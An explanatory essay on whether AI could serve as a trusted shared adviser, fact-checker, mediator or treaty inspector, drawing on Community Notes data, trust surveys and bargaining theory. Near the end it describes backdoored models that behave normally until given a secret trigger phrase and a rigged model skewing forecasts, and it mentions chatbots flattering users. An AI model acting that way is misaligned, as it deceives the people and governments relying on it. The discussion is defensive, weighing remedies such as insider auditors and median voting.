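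Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, explain that the algorithm infers each rater's viewpoint from past ratings. Nobody tells it who is on the left or the right, but the viewpoints it finds match political ideology closely. It then separates how helpful a note is from how far the note appeals to one side. In simplified form:

rating = note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

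Suppose left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1 and right-leaning raters +1, and that 90% of the people who rate two notes lean left.

| | Rating from the left | Rating from the right | Average rating | Slant | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.92 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| Note B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.8 |

Note A has the higher average because most of the raters share its slant. The algorithm attributes part of that average to slant and ranks Note B first. It also pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero, so a note needs a fair number of ratings before it can appear.

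Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI systems that propose Community Notes. People still do all the rating, as *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had proposed. This design is attractive for a shared adviser because nobody has to trust the AI. Each AI-written note is shown publicly only if people from both camps, who can see that an AI wrote it, approve it.

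Li and Bakker built an AI note writer and ran it from November 2025 to January 2026. One model searched for evidence, and a second decided whether a note was warranted and wrote it. The second model wrote no note on 29% of posts because people were unlikely to find them misleading, and none on another 6.9% because there was too little evidence. The system published 1,614 notes, which the researchers compared with 1,332 notes people had written on the same posts.

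X showed 18% of the notes written by people and 13% of those written by the AI, but the comparison was unfair to the AI. It could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it, so its notes tended to arrive later and had a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes. The algorithm penalises notes with few ratings.

The researchers corrected for this in two ways. First, they compared individual ratings, scored from 0 to 1. AI notes scored about 0.10 higher than human notes among both neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning ones. Second, they recalculated the notes' scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, a small but statistically significant difference. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the two ratings tied 71% of the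 time, the AI note was rated higher 15.8% of the time, and the human note was rated higher 13.2% of the time.

Li and Bakker conclude that AI notes did better than human notes across the political spectrum. This holds for the three groups' averages, but the coefficients in their main model imply that the advantage disappears at a viewpoint score of about 0.55 (anything above 0.15 counts as right-leaning) and that raters further to the right would prefer the human notes. The AI notes had their broadest appeal among moderates, who least need help reaching agreement.

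Raters more often credited AI notes than human ones with good sources and neutral language, and less often called them argumentative or biased. But among raters with reservations about a note, 24% called AI notes incorrect and 22.6% called human notes incorrect, which is not a significant difference. The AI's advantage seems to have come from tone and sourcing, and the ratings don't show that it made fewer errors. Raters also complained more often that an AI note wasn't needed, typically because it had corrected a joke. The AI's advantage was largest on health and conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources are plentiful, and it had little or none on posts about AI-generated content.

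AI has since come to write most of the Community Notes shown on X. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI writer that X's Community Notes team built on Grok models. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of the notes proposed on X and 52% of those shown, while using only 22% of the raters' effort. Among posts that received a note, 42% had only AI notes and 30% had only human ones. The number of notes shown each day has risen by 86% since AI writers were introduced.

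X's AI note writer includes a model trained on what people had found helpful. Another model picks posts where a note is likely to succeed, and a third deletes notes whose first ratings look poor. An AI writer can also submit more notes if more of them succeed. The limit is 50 notes a day for a writer whose successes exceed its rejections by 10% of its output, and 500 a day at 20%.

All of this pushes the AI to write notes that both sides will accept, which are usually but not always the true ones. Miller and colleagues cite a study that found 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate, though people wrote those notes. But sometimes one side won't accept a true correction. An AI that is good at predicting approval will learn not to write notes on such posts, and readers can't tell them from posts that needed no correction. Even before AI wrote notes, many corrections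 failed because one side rejected them or too few people rated them. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites research showing that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never display one.

Notes affect behavior, which few of the laboratory studies measured. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which reposts of misleading posts fell by 46% once a note was attached. However, *Needs More Ratings* reports that notes have historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement. Together, these figures imply that a note prevents only about 9% of the sharing a post would otherwise have had. Writing notes faster should help, and X's AI writer wrote the first note on 60% of the posts where it competed with other writers. But volunteers still need time to rate each note.

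Some evidence suggests that Grok's instant verdicts are drawing people away from Community Notes, which is slower. Indicator describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who used data from the three months before Grok joined X to project how Community Notes would have fared without it. Over the next three months, requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the projection. Bobek and colleagues see the two systems as complementary, because few posts attracted both and a request to Grok didn't predict whether a note would follow. But they compared individual posts, which wouldn't reveal volunteers who had stopped writing notes altogether, so they can't rule out that Grok is drawing people away. The decline Zhou and Hou found could also have had other causes.

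If people are switching from Community Notes to Grok, they are giving up a safeguard for speed. Grok's replies aren't checked before they are posted, whereas a Community Note must first be approved by people who usually disagree with each other.

### Whether chatbots pull opinion towards experts

Some writers expect chatbots to narrow political divisions even if nobody designs a shared adviser. The philosopher Dan Williams made this case in his March 2026 essay *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*. In passages quoted in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026), Williams argues that social media shifted influence from experts to the general public and that LLMs "are a technocratising force" that shifts it back. Social media companies profit from attention, which outrage attracts, whereas AI companies compete to sell expert-level intelligence. False or fiercely partisan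 answers would damage their product and expose them to lawsuits.

Williams builds on Matthews, who divides media into those that make people's pictures of the world diverge, such as the sixteenth-century printing press, and those that make them converge, such as American television news when there were only three networks. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the televisions in use at dinner time were showing one of the three newscasts. Chatbots fall in the second group with television, because a model behaves much the same for everyone until a user gives it some context.

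Later that month, John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* tried to measure the effect. James Rosen-Birch describes the method critically in *UnHerd* (2026). Burn-Murdoch had language models play users and gave half of them political opinions taken from survey data. The simulated users then discussed political topics with the leading chatbots. He estimated each user's opinion after the conversation as a weighted average of the user's initial position (80%) and the chatbot's response (20%). The results suggested that chatbots nudge people away from extremes, with Grok pulling them towards the centre-right and ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek towards the centre-left.

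The simulation had no human participants. Its formula moves each user a fifth of the way toward the chatbot's answer. If two users start at 90 and 20 on a 100-point scale and the chatbot answers 50 to both, they move to 82 and 26, and the gap between them shrinks from 70 points to 56. The gap would shrink by a fifth for any two users who get the same answer, whether real people would find the chatbot convincing or ignore it.

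Burn-Murdoch justified the 20% weight by citing the large British persuasion experiments described earlier. Rosen-Birch points out that those experiments tested chatbots that were trying to persuade people, so they give no reason to assume that everyone moves a fifth of the way towards whatever a chatbot says.

The simulation does provide evidence about what chatbots say, which is part of the thesis. If chatbots echoed their users, they couldn't bring anyone together. If the chatbot had told the user at 90 that the right answer was 95, and the user at 20 that it was 15, the same formula would have widened the gap between them from 70 points to 72. Rosen-Birch thinks such flattery is common enough to undermine the thesis. Matthews names it as the main reason for doubt, but guesses that it affects a minority of users after long conversations. A simulated user is a poor way to measure how common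 it is, since it may not push back, sulk or rephrase the question as a person would.

*Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a post on the left-wing British blog From Arse to Elbow, argues that Burn-Murdoch's survey data came from questions designed to emphasise the differences between Democrats and Republicans, so that the position at the far left of the scale was essentially Barack Obama's. Moving someone away from that position would hardly rescue them from extremism. The post also notes that the chatbots' leanings match their owners' preferences. If Republicans keep choosing Grok while Democrats choose its rivals, each camp could become more moderate and still settle around a different centre.

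It also objects to treating expert opinion and moderate opinion as the same thing. On climate change, experts overwhelmingly agree, and a position halfway between them and their opponents is less accurate than the expert view. A chatbot therefore cannot always move people toward both the evidence and the political middle.

Direct evidence on the public is scarce. A survey of 2,499 British adults by the UK's AI Security Institute found that 32% of chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, had used AI to look for political information around the 2024 general election. These figures don't show what those voters came to believe. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will still consume little political news when AI is everywhere, and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to achieve. To test the Williams thesis properly, researchers would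 have to assign some people to use chatbots for news over several months and others not to, then compare how far apart each group's partisans ended up.

Even if chatbots do draw people together, the view they come to share may be wrong. From Arse to Elbow argues that some opinions now on the fringe will turn out to be right, and that a system trained to express conventional wisdom will marginalise them. Matthews's own comparison, with the period when most Americans got their news from three similar programmes, supports the worry. In 1961 the head of CBS fired the reporter Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, activists challenging segregation on buses in the South.

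## Surveys and experiments on whose AI people trust

A shared AI adviser needs the trust of people in every political camp, but few Americans in any camp say they trust AI much on politics. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) surveyed 1,036 American adults in July and August about 15 sources. It asked them, regardless of how often they used each source, "how much do you trust information from them about the government?" The table gives the answers for five sources.

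| Source | A great deal or quite a bit | A moderate amount | Only a little or not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public TV or radio | 27% | 28% | 45% |
| National newspapers | 20% | 31% | 48% |
| The president | 15% | 21% | 63% |
| Federal agencies | 11% | 33% | 54% |
| AI chatbots | 7% | 22% | 71% |

Chatbots came last of the 15, although the share of people who trusted them at least moderately had risen from 18% in 2024 to 29%. AP-NORC also found that 9% would be very or extremely likely to consider something a fact because an AI had verified it, compared with 49% who would do so because scientists had.

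Other wordings give different results. When the same people rated how often various things are based on facts, 16% answered "always" or "often" for chatbots and 18% for media reporting. Government Technology's *Do Americans trust AI more than they trust the government?* describes a November 2025 survey of 1,501 adults by the firm Proof Strategies, in which 37% trusted AI searches to provide reliable information and 31% trusted information from the U.S. government. AP-NORC found the reverse ranking, even when moderate trust is counted. This may be because AP-NORC asked only about information on the government, which agencies know first-hand. The phrase "AI searches" may also make people think of a search engine with links they can check.

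### Differences between parties

Republicans and Democrats seem to distrust AI about equally. 660 AM The Answer's *Most Americans don't trust AI for news* (2026) describes a June poll of 2,585 people for the news service The Center Square, in which 57% of voters had little or no trust in AI for information about politics and current events, with similar answers across the parties. That is better for a shared adviser than a large partisan gap, but neither side trusts AI much.

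Which party trusts the government more can also change quickly. AP-NORC reports that between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share of Republicans with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies rose from 26% to 49%, while the share of Democrats fell from 72% to 41%. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports a similar reversal in confidence that the government can regulate AI effectively. If the government ran a shared AI adviser, each change of the president's party might raise trust in it among one party's supporters and lower it among the other's.

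The parties also disagree about how much an arbiter of facts could do. In the AP-NORC poll, 52% of Democrats but 36% of Republicans blamed political division mainly on Americans relying on different facts. Most Republicans blamed different beliefs about how to address the country's problems, and an accurate forecast might not change those beliefs.

### Differences between countries

In a survey by the communications firm Edelman, reported in Axios's *Trust in AI is much higher in China than in the U.S.*, 72% of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. The question was about AI in general. Most people in China use Chinese chatbots, so the 72% may reflect trust in systems that few Americans would accept as a shared authority. It also doesn't show that Chinese users would trust an American system.

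A reputation for skill doesn't guarantee trust either, since people can consider a system excellent and still distrust the government behind it. *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a poll by the consultancy Public First of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, not including China. In 11 of those countries, people thought China was ahead of the United States in AI capability, but China still trailed on trust.

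No major power is trusted worldwide to regulate AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries in which a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. But in some countries, including Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka, people trusted China more than the United States, according to a later Pew survey of 37 countries described in The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). These questions are about regulators, not chatbots, but a state choosing an AI system to advise on a treaty would care who oversees that system.

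### Stated trust, reliance and well-placed trust

Surveys like these measure stated trust, which is how much people say they trust a source. Reliance is how much they use the source or act on its answers. Trust is well placed if people accept the source's correct answers and reject its wrong ones.

Suppose an adviser gives two people the same ten answers, of which eight are right. Dana accepts all ten and ends up with two false beliefs. Eli accepts seven of the right answers and rejects one right answer and both wrong ones. Dana relies on the adviser more and would probably report more trust in a survey, but Eli's trust is better placed.

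People may rely on AI more or less than their stated trust in it would suggest. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15% of American adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% a year earlier. Of those who ever got news this way, 57% said they came across inaccurate information at least sometimes, so many people use a source they know makes mistakes. *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026), which draws on brand surveys by the polling company Morning Consult, finds that consumers' trust in AI has fallen even as use has grown.

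People may also act on a source they say they distrust. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 14,000 Americans in which fact-checkers' warning labels reduced the sharing of false headlines by about 25% overall, and by more than 16% among people with little trust in fact-checkers. An adviser that scores low on trust in a poll may therefore still have influence.

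Reliance on AI for politics is still low. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of American adults were using chatbots for information about that year's elections in October 2026. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) found that 9% of undecided voters were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 15% of those voting for Democrats and 17% of those voting for Republicans. Shulman's hope that a small share of voters would take an AI's advice and switch parties depends on open-minded voters asking for it, and undecided voters were the least likely of these three groups to consult a chatbot.

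Polls can't show whether trust is well placed, because that requires knowing which answers were right. The people polled may not know this either. Only 20% of Americans find it easy to verify whether information from AI is accurate, according to Torres's (2026) summary of *State of the Facts 2026*. Researchers can test whether trust is well placed by giving people answers that the researchers know to be right or wrong.

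### AI and human fact-checkers

Researchers at Penn State University and elsewhere tested whether the label on a fact-check changes how much people trust it. They showed 291 Americans six headlines in simulated social media posts (McVerry, 2026, *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons*). Some posts had a label crediting the fact-check to an AI system, and others had one crediting it to people. Headlines rated "false" came with an explanation based on contradicting evidence, an explanation based on suspicious wording, or no explanation.

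On average, participants trusted AI and human fact-checkers equally. They saw machines as objective and accurate but lacking human judgment, and the two stereotypes cancelled out. They preferred AI for scanning large numbers of posts for warning signs, and people for piecing together evidence from several sources. With only 291 participants, the experiment could have missed a small difference.

An average that depends on two opposing stereotypes could easily shift in either direction. Participants thought people were better than AI at interpreting complicated situations, which most political disputes involve. They also preferred some explanation to none, which is consistent with the conspiracy experiments, where people changed their minds mostly because of evidence.

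### Chatbots with a political leaning

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, tested fact-checking chatbots that leaned openly to one side. They built two from the same model, GPT-5.1. One searched only left-leaning outlets, such as The Guardian and Mother Jones, and the other only right-leaning ones, such as Fox News and Breitbart. They also instructed each chatbot to reflect its side's principles. The content therefore differed along with the source, unlike in the Penn State experiment.

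In the first study, 412 American adults rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale. They then checked four with one chatbot and four with the other, and rated all eight again. In the second study, 293 people chose one of the two chatbots and used it to check all eight. The table shows how much trust in the headlines changed on average.

| Headline and verdict | First study | Second study |
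|---|---|---|
| True headline, chatbot said true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True headline, chatbot said false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, chatbot said false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headline, chatbot said true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

Both chatbots changed people's minds, including those of people on the other side. In the first study, political distance mattered only when a true headline was unwelcome to a participant's side. In that situation, which a shared adviser would often face, a chatbot that seemed politically distant raised trust in the headline less than one that seemed moderate. But a chatbot that seemed close to the participant's own politics had no clear advantage over the moderate one, so an adviser may not need to share someone's politics as long as it doesn't seem to belong to the opposing camp.

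When a headline was true, a wrong verdict lowered participants' trust in the headline about as much as a right one raised it, so they showed little ability to tell good verdicts from bad. They did better with false headlines, where a wrong verdict shifted their trust about 58% as much as a right one in the first study and 32% as much in the second. These chatbots did more good than harm because they were right in 80% to 91% of cases, depending on the chatbot and the type of headline.

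### Conversational style

A friendly manner can make people trust an AI more even when it is no more accurate. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes another Penn State experiment, in which 477 people thought they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each sent it one question from a prepared list and got a wrong answer, in either a more or a less conversational style. People found the more conversational version more credible, even when it made absurd claims, such as that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy.

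A small warning icon did not reduce trust in the answer. Some participants also had a button that led to a check of the evidence. Nearly half of them clicked it, and it reduced trust only among those who did. Some of the people who clicked may have been more sceptical to begin with.

A company could therefore raise its chatbot's trust ratings by making it chattier. The parties to a dispute would do better to judge an AI adviser by how often it has been right than by how much its users like it.

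### Whether people accept an AI's decision as fair

Whether the losing side would accept an AI's ruling depends on what researchers call perceived legitimacy. Most experiments on perceived legitimacy predate today's chatbots.

How much people trust an algorithm depends partly on the kind of decision it makes. *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions* (Lee, 2018) asked people about decisions that a manager or an algorithm might make at work. Participants thought the algorithm was as fair as the manager at mechanical tasks such as scheduling shifts, but less fair at hiring and evaluating staff. High stakes alone don't seem to stop people from accepting automated decisions, though. *In AI we trust?* (Araujo, Helberger and colleagues, 2020) found that Dutch adults often rated automated decisions as highly as human experts' decisions, or higher, in media, health and justice.

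It also matters whether people keep a role in decisions. Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union*, compared decisions made by EU politicians, by an AI, and by both together. The 572 participants tended to see decisions by the AI alone as illegitimate. They rated joint decisions as highly as those by politicians alone for process and results, but thought politicians alone gave citizens more say.

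*Factors influencing perceived fairness in algorithmic decision-making* (Wang, Harper and Zhu, 2020) reports an experiment in which people rated an algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour. This effect was larger than that of learning that the algorithm was very biased against certain groups. Every ruling on a dispute disappoints someone, so approval of an AI arbitrator before its first case is a poor guide to how the loser will see it afterwards. Two governments in a border dispute would also have far more to lose than the participants in any of these experiments.

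### One common system or one for each side

When He and colleagues let people choose a chatbot, 88.8% of liberals took the left-leaning one and 64.2% of conservatives took the right-leaning one. Separate left- and right-leaning systems would therefore attract people who might never consult a neutral one. This fits Edelman's 2026 survey, reported by ASIS International, which found that 70% of people are unwilling or hesitant to trust someone whose values, facts or background differ from their own.

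The two chatbots must have agreed on most headlines, because their accuracy implies that both were right about at least two thirds of the true ones and three quarters of the false ones. But when they differed, they could have created disagreement between people who had none. Suppose two people trust a true headline equally, and one person's chatbot calls it true while the other's calls it false. If both people respond like the average participant in the first study, they end up about 1.9 points apart on a scale that spans only 4 points.

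A common system avoids that problem, and the experiment suggests that people will learn from an adviser they wouldn't have chosen. The difficulty is getting them to consult it. Trusted people from each side could vouch for it. Glauser describes a study by Martel and colleagues in which both Democrats and Republicans preferred expert fact-checkers to ordinary people. However, they could consider a jury of ordinary people at least as trustworthy as the experts if it was large, had equal numbers from each political group and let its members consult each other. Those juries judged content, so researchers still need to test whether people would trust an AI that such a jury approved.

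## How a shared adviser might support agreements between states

War destroys lives and property, so two governments that dispute a territory would usually both prefer some division of it to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why they sometimes fight anyway. He set aside wars that happen because leaders are irrational, or because leaders enjoy the benefits while soldiers and citizens bear the harm. For rational leaders acting in their country's interest, he found two main explanations. Each side may have private information about its strength or willingness to fight, and a motive to lie about it. Or they may have a commitment problem, where they agree on the facts but can't trust each other to keep a bargain. A shared AI adviser could help much more with private information than with commitment.

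### How a forecast can make a deal possible

Suppose countries A and B dispute a province worth 100 to each. In a war, the winner takes all of it and each side loses 10 from the fighting. A thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, so fighting is worth 70 − 10 = 60 to A. B thinks A's chance is only 40%, so fighting is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to B. No division satisfies both, because A won't settle for less than 60 and B will concede at most 50.

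If both states accept an adviser's forecast that A has a 55% chance of winning a war, A will settle for as little as 45 and B will concede up to 65. Any division that gives A between 45 and 65 is then better for both than war.

| A's estimate of its chance | B's estimate of A's chance | Least A would accept | Most B would concede | Possible deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40% | 60 | 50 | None |
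| 65% | 45% | 55 | 55 | Exactly 55 |
| 55% | 55% | 45 | 65 | 45 to 65 |

The two sides don't have to agree completely. A war would cost them 20 in total, so a deal is possible if A's estimate is no more than 20 percentage points above B's. In the conspiracy experiments, talking with an AI lowered belief by about 11 points on average. If A's estimate fell by that much, from 70% to 59%, the gap would shrink to 19 points, just small enough for a deal. A defence ministry may be harder to persuade than a volunteer on an online panel, though it also has more to lose by being wrong.

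Even an inaccurate forecast could help two states avoid a war if both believed it. If A's true chance of winning was 80% but both sides believed it was 55%, they could still sign a deal. But A would get at most 65 from the deal, when fighting would have been worth 70, so it might reopen the dispute if it discovered the error.

### When both sides accept the forecast and still fight

Now suppose both sides accept that A's chance is 55% today and will rise to 80% in five years, because A is building a larger army. By then, fighting will be worth 70 to A, so B can expect to keep at most 30. Fighting now is worth 45 − 10 = 35 to B, so B attacks even though the two governments agree on every number.

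A would like to prevent this, because an immediate war is worth only 45 to A. It would promise to leave B with 40 for ever. But in five years A could break the promise and demand 70, and no authority above the two states could stop it. Fearon argues that this inability to make a binding promise, rather than the shift in power itself, causes preventive wars.

An accurate forecast can even start such a war. If B had expected A's chance of winning to stay at 55%, it would have made a deal. An honest adviser that tells B that this chance will rise to 80% gives B a reason to attack.

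The two sides need to change the payoffs. A could immediately give B more than 5 in a form that A couldn't take back. Or they could sign a treaty that limits A's army. If the treaty kept A's chance of winning below 75%, B could hope to keep more than 35, so a deal that B prefers to fighting would be possible again.

Someone then has to check quickly that A respects the limit. Once A's chance of winning passes 60%, fighting is worth less than 30 to B, so B would do better to accept the bad deal. A yearly inspection that found A at 65% would come too late for B to act on it.

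Some prizes are hard to divide. Fearon's example is which prince should take the Spanish throne. He doubts that many disputes are indivisible by nature, since states can usually offer something else in return or take turns. Powell (2006) argues that these cases are really commitment problems. Suppose A and B draw lots for the throne, with a 55% chance for A. The draw is worth 55 to A and 45 to B, so both prefer it to war. But if B loses, it gets nothing by honouring the result and 35 by fighting. Even if an adviser ran the draw fairly, the loser would still have a reason to go to war.

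*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two explanations to a race for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It argues that both problems, but especially the commitment problem, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state builds it. That state would be in A's position, but its power would rise much more steeply, so its promises of restraint would be harder to believe.

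### A common forecaster

The simplest role for a shared adviser is to give both governments the same forecasts. Whether the forecasts would narrow the 30-point gap depends on why the governments disagree. If A's generals are overconfident about evidence that everyone can see, a forecaster with a good record might correct them. Fearon's theory leaves out such mistakes because it assumes rational leaders, but a forecaster that uses only public information would help most with them.

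If country A's confidence comes from a secret weapon, a public forecast of 55% won't change its mind, because the forecaster doesn't know about the weapon. A also can't easily convince country B that the weapon exists. A country without one would also gain by claiming to have it, and if A revealed the design to prove its claim, B could prepare a defence.

Both governments could instead give their secrets to the forecaster alone. But the forecast might reveal them. If the published figure jumped from 55% to 70% after A submitted its secrets, B would learn that A had something important. A could also submit plans for a weapon that didn't exist, so a forecaster that uses secrets has to be able to check them, which is part of an inspector's job.

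A public forecast might help when leaders don't personally suffer from their wars. Suppose the leaders of A and B would bear none of a war's harm or expense themselves. Even if both accept the 55% forecast, the only division that satisfies both is an exact 55–45 split. If voters had seen a trusted forecast of the casualties and expense, they could hold the leaders responsible. That would give the leaders some personal reason to avoid war and widen the range of possible deals. This is Shulman's argument about blame again, and it works only on leaders who have something to fear from the public.

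### A negotiator that keeps secrets

Once A and B accept the 55% forecast, they still have to choose a point between 45 and 65. If A admits that it would take 45, B will offer 45. Both sides therefore hide their limits and may miss a deal that both would accept. Failed talks can also leave a country worse off, because its rival has learned how far it was willing to go.

A language model could mediate inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer chip whose contents the machine's owner can't read or alter. The process would have five steps:

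1. Both governments inspect and approve the model's instructions and the software that runs it.
2. Each sends its true limits and conditions, encrypted so that only the program in the sealed part can read them.
3. The model looks for terms that both would accept.
4. It reports either those terms or that no deal is possible.
5. It deletes the submissions.

Cryptographic methods that don't use AI can already compare private information without revealing it. For example, three colleagues can find out which of them earns the most without anyone disclosing a salary. But these methods need a precise formula, and diplomats negotiate in ordinary language. A language model could interpret an offer to withdraw from a valley if inspectors may visit a port, and it might find a trade that neither government had considered.

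Each side can still gain by lying about its limit, even if the mediator keeps the submissions secret. Suppose the mediator splits the difference between the two limits. If both sides tell the truth, it proposes 55. If A claims that its limit is 55 instead of 45, the mediator proposes 60. But if B also exaggerates, claiming that it will concede only 50, the mediator reports that no deal is possible, although every division between 45 and 65 would have been better for both sides than war. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when two bargainers each know only their own limit, no voluntary procedure can find every worthwhile deal without outside money. In peace talks, that money sometimes comes from a third country willing to pay for a settlement.

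A report that no deal is possible also reveals information about the other side's limit. If B submitted a limit of 50, it knows that A's submitted limit is higher. By trying again with 60 and then 55, B could work out A's limit quite closely. The governments would have to restrict the number of attempts, or the process would leak the information it was supposed to protect.

Unlike the mediator in a mediated equilibrium, which carries out the players' moves, this mediator can only propose terms, so it can't solve a commitment problem. The existing trials also took place under conditions very different from these. AI helped Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders draft joint demands during a war, but the peacebuilders couldn't commit a government to anything, and nobody had to disclose a final offer.

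### What secure hardware can prove

The chips needed to check which program a shared adviser is running already exist. In the Center for Humane Technology's podcast *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*, Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security explains that chips from Intel, AMD and Nvidia include a trusted execution environment or something similar. The chip takes a digital fingerprint of the program that ran and signs it with a cryptographic key. If the fingerprint matches the program that both governments approved, they know that nobody swapped it for another, though they still have to take a lot on trust.

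| Claim | Does a valid signature prove it? |
|---|---|
| The approved program ran | Yes, if the chip and its key are secure |
| The machine's owner couldn't read the submissions | Yes, on the same condition |
| The model treats both sides equally | No |
| The submissions are true | No |
| The parties will keep their agreement | No |
| Nobody is using other chips for something forbidden | No |

The condition in the first two rows would be hard for rival states to meet. China would have to trust a key that an American company had put in the chip, and whichever country had the machine on its territory could try to break it open in a well-equipped laboratory.

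Hardware protects well against someone reading a confidential submission or secretly changing the mediator's instructions, but not against a model that was already biased when both governments approved it. Requiring several different models to agree would help with biases they don't share.

### A confidential inspector

Checking compliance may be the most valuable of the three roles, because it addresses the commitment problem. A limit on state A's army reassures state B only if B can tell whether A is respecting it. But inspectors who see enough to judge compliance may also see military secrets.

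Engineers found a way to identify banned missiles while revealing little else about their design. On the Center for Humane Technology podcast, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress describes how the United States and the Soviet Union enforced the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned a class of missiles that could strike within minutes. Railway wagons leaving a Soviet missile factory passed through an X-ray scanner that measured the diameter of each missile, which was enough to identify a banned type.

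The scanner never collected the secrets, so nobody had to trust it to keep them. An AI auditor of the kind Forethought describes would instead read everything and report only whether the country was complying. It could apply much more complicated rules than a maximum diameter, such as a ban on offensive research in laboratories that also do defensive work. But the inspected country would have to trust it not to leak, and the other country would have to trust it not to miss anything, without being able to check its conclusion against the evidence.

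METR, which evaluates AI systems, has already carried out an inspection of roughly this kind at an AI company. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR saw confidential evidence and could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

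Treaty inspectors could copy that arrangement, so that the other side would at least know how much it was taking on trust. The inspection also shows that secrets can be hard to reduce to a simple verdict. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. An AI inspector that could answer only "complying" or "not complying" would hide such doubts from the government that most needed to know about them.

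Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* goes further, describing the company's plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and track measures such as how much AI research is done by AI. Permanent inspectors could notice a change within days, which matters if a late warning is useless, as in B's case. However, Anthropic chose to let these evaluators in, and a government cheating on a treaty would have strong reasons to keep inspectors out.

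An agreement between states to limit AI would need inspectors for data centres, and the industry's concentration would help them. According to Fist, Nvidia designs about 90% of the world's AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures about 90% of those, and large American cloud companies use around 70%. A few firms could therefore introduce new verification features almost everywhere. Egan adds that power use and activity patterns can help show whether chips are training a model or running an existing one, without inspectors looking at the data, though this research is at an early stage.

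Today's chips can sign a statement about what they ran only if the operator chooses to have them do so. A country could therefore produce honest records for 50 declared data centres and train a forbidden model in an undeclared one. Egan says that many chips are probably already untracked. An AI inspector, however capable, can check only the data centres it knows about.

There is some political interest in building such verification tools. Egan points to talks between the United States and China after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, and Fist says that both governments worry about criminals or terrorists getting AI that is good at cyberattacks. That shared worry is a better starting point than arms control between them, because neither government gains when a criminal gang gets a powerful model. The same tools could later support an agreement that limits the governments themselves.

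### Why rivals would distrust the same model

In all three roles, both governments have to trust the AI. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that earning that trust should be fairly easy once the technology is mature, because each country will be able to train its own adviser from textbook knowledge. It is harder earlier, when one country is far ahead, because the country behind can't build an equally good adviser and can't safely use its rival's.

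Shulman compares the problem to checking Windows. Russian or Chinese security agencies can search it for flaws that would let American spies in, but they can't be sure of finding every one. A developer can also train an AI model to behave normally until it receives a secret phrase, as researchers have shown by doing it themselves. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal this, because testers wouldn't know which phrase to type.

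The leading country also has a reason to refuse a thorough inspection. Its rival would want the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves, but anyone who has the weights can run the model. If the talks are about AI safety rules and sharing the proceeds from AI, handing over the weights would give up much of the leader's bargaining power before the talks began.

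Wiblin suggested that the leading country could share its training data instead, so that the other country could repeat the training and check that it got the same weights. Shulman thought this too optimistic. Programmers have hidden flaws in open-source software, where anyone can read the code, so even a complete record of how a model was made may not be enough. A fuller record still helps, because it gives a saboteur more chances to make a mistake.

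Shulman's main human remedy is for each party to have people it trusts among those who build, train and audit the model. He also suggests technical remedies, either giving a model extra training that stops any hidden habits from controlling its behaviour or having several models vote. Suppose three models forecast A's chance of winning, and A has rigged one of them to answer 90% so that B will concede more. The other two answer 52% and 55%. The average is about 66%, but the middle answer is 55%, so using the middle answer makes the rigged model almost harmless. This fails if A rigs two of the models.

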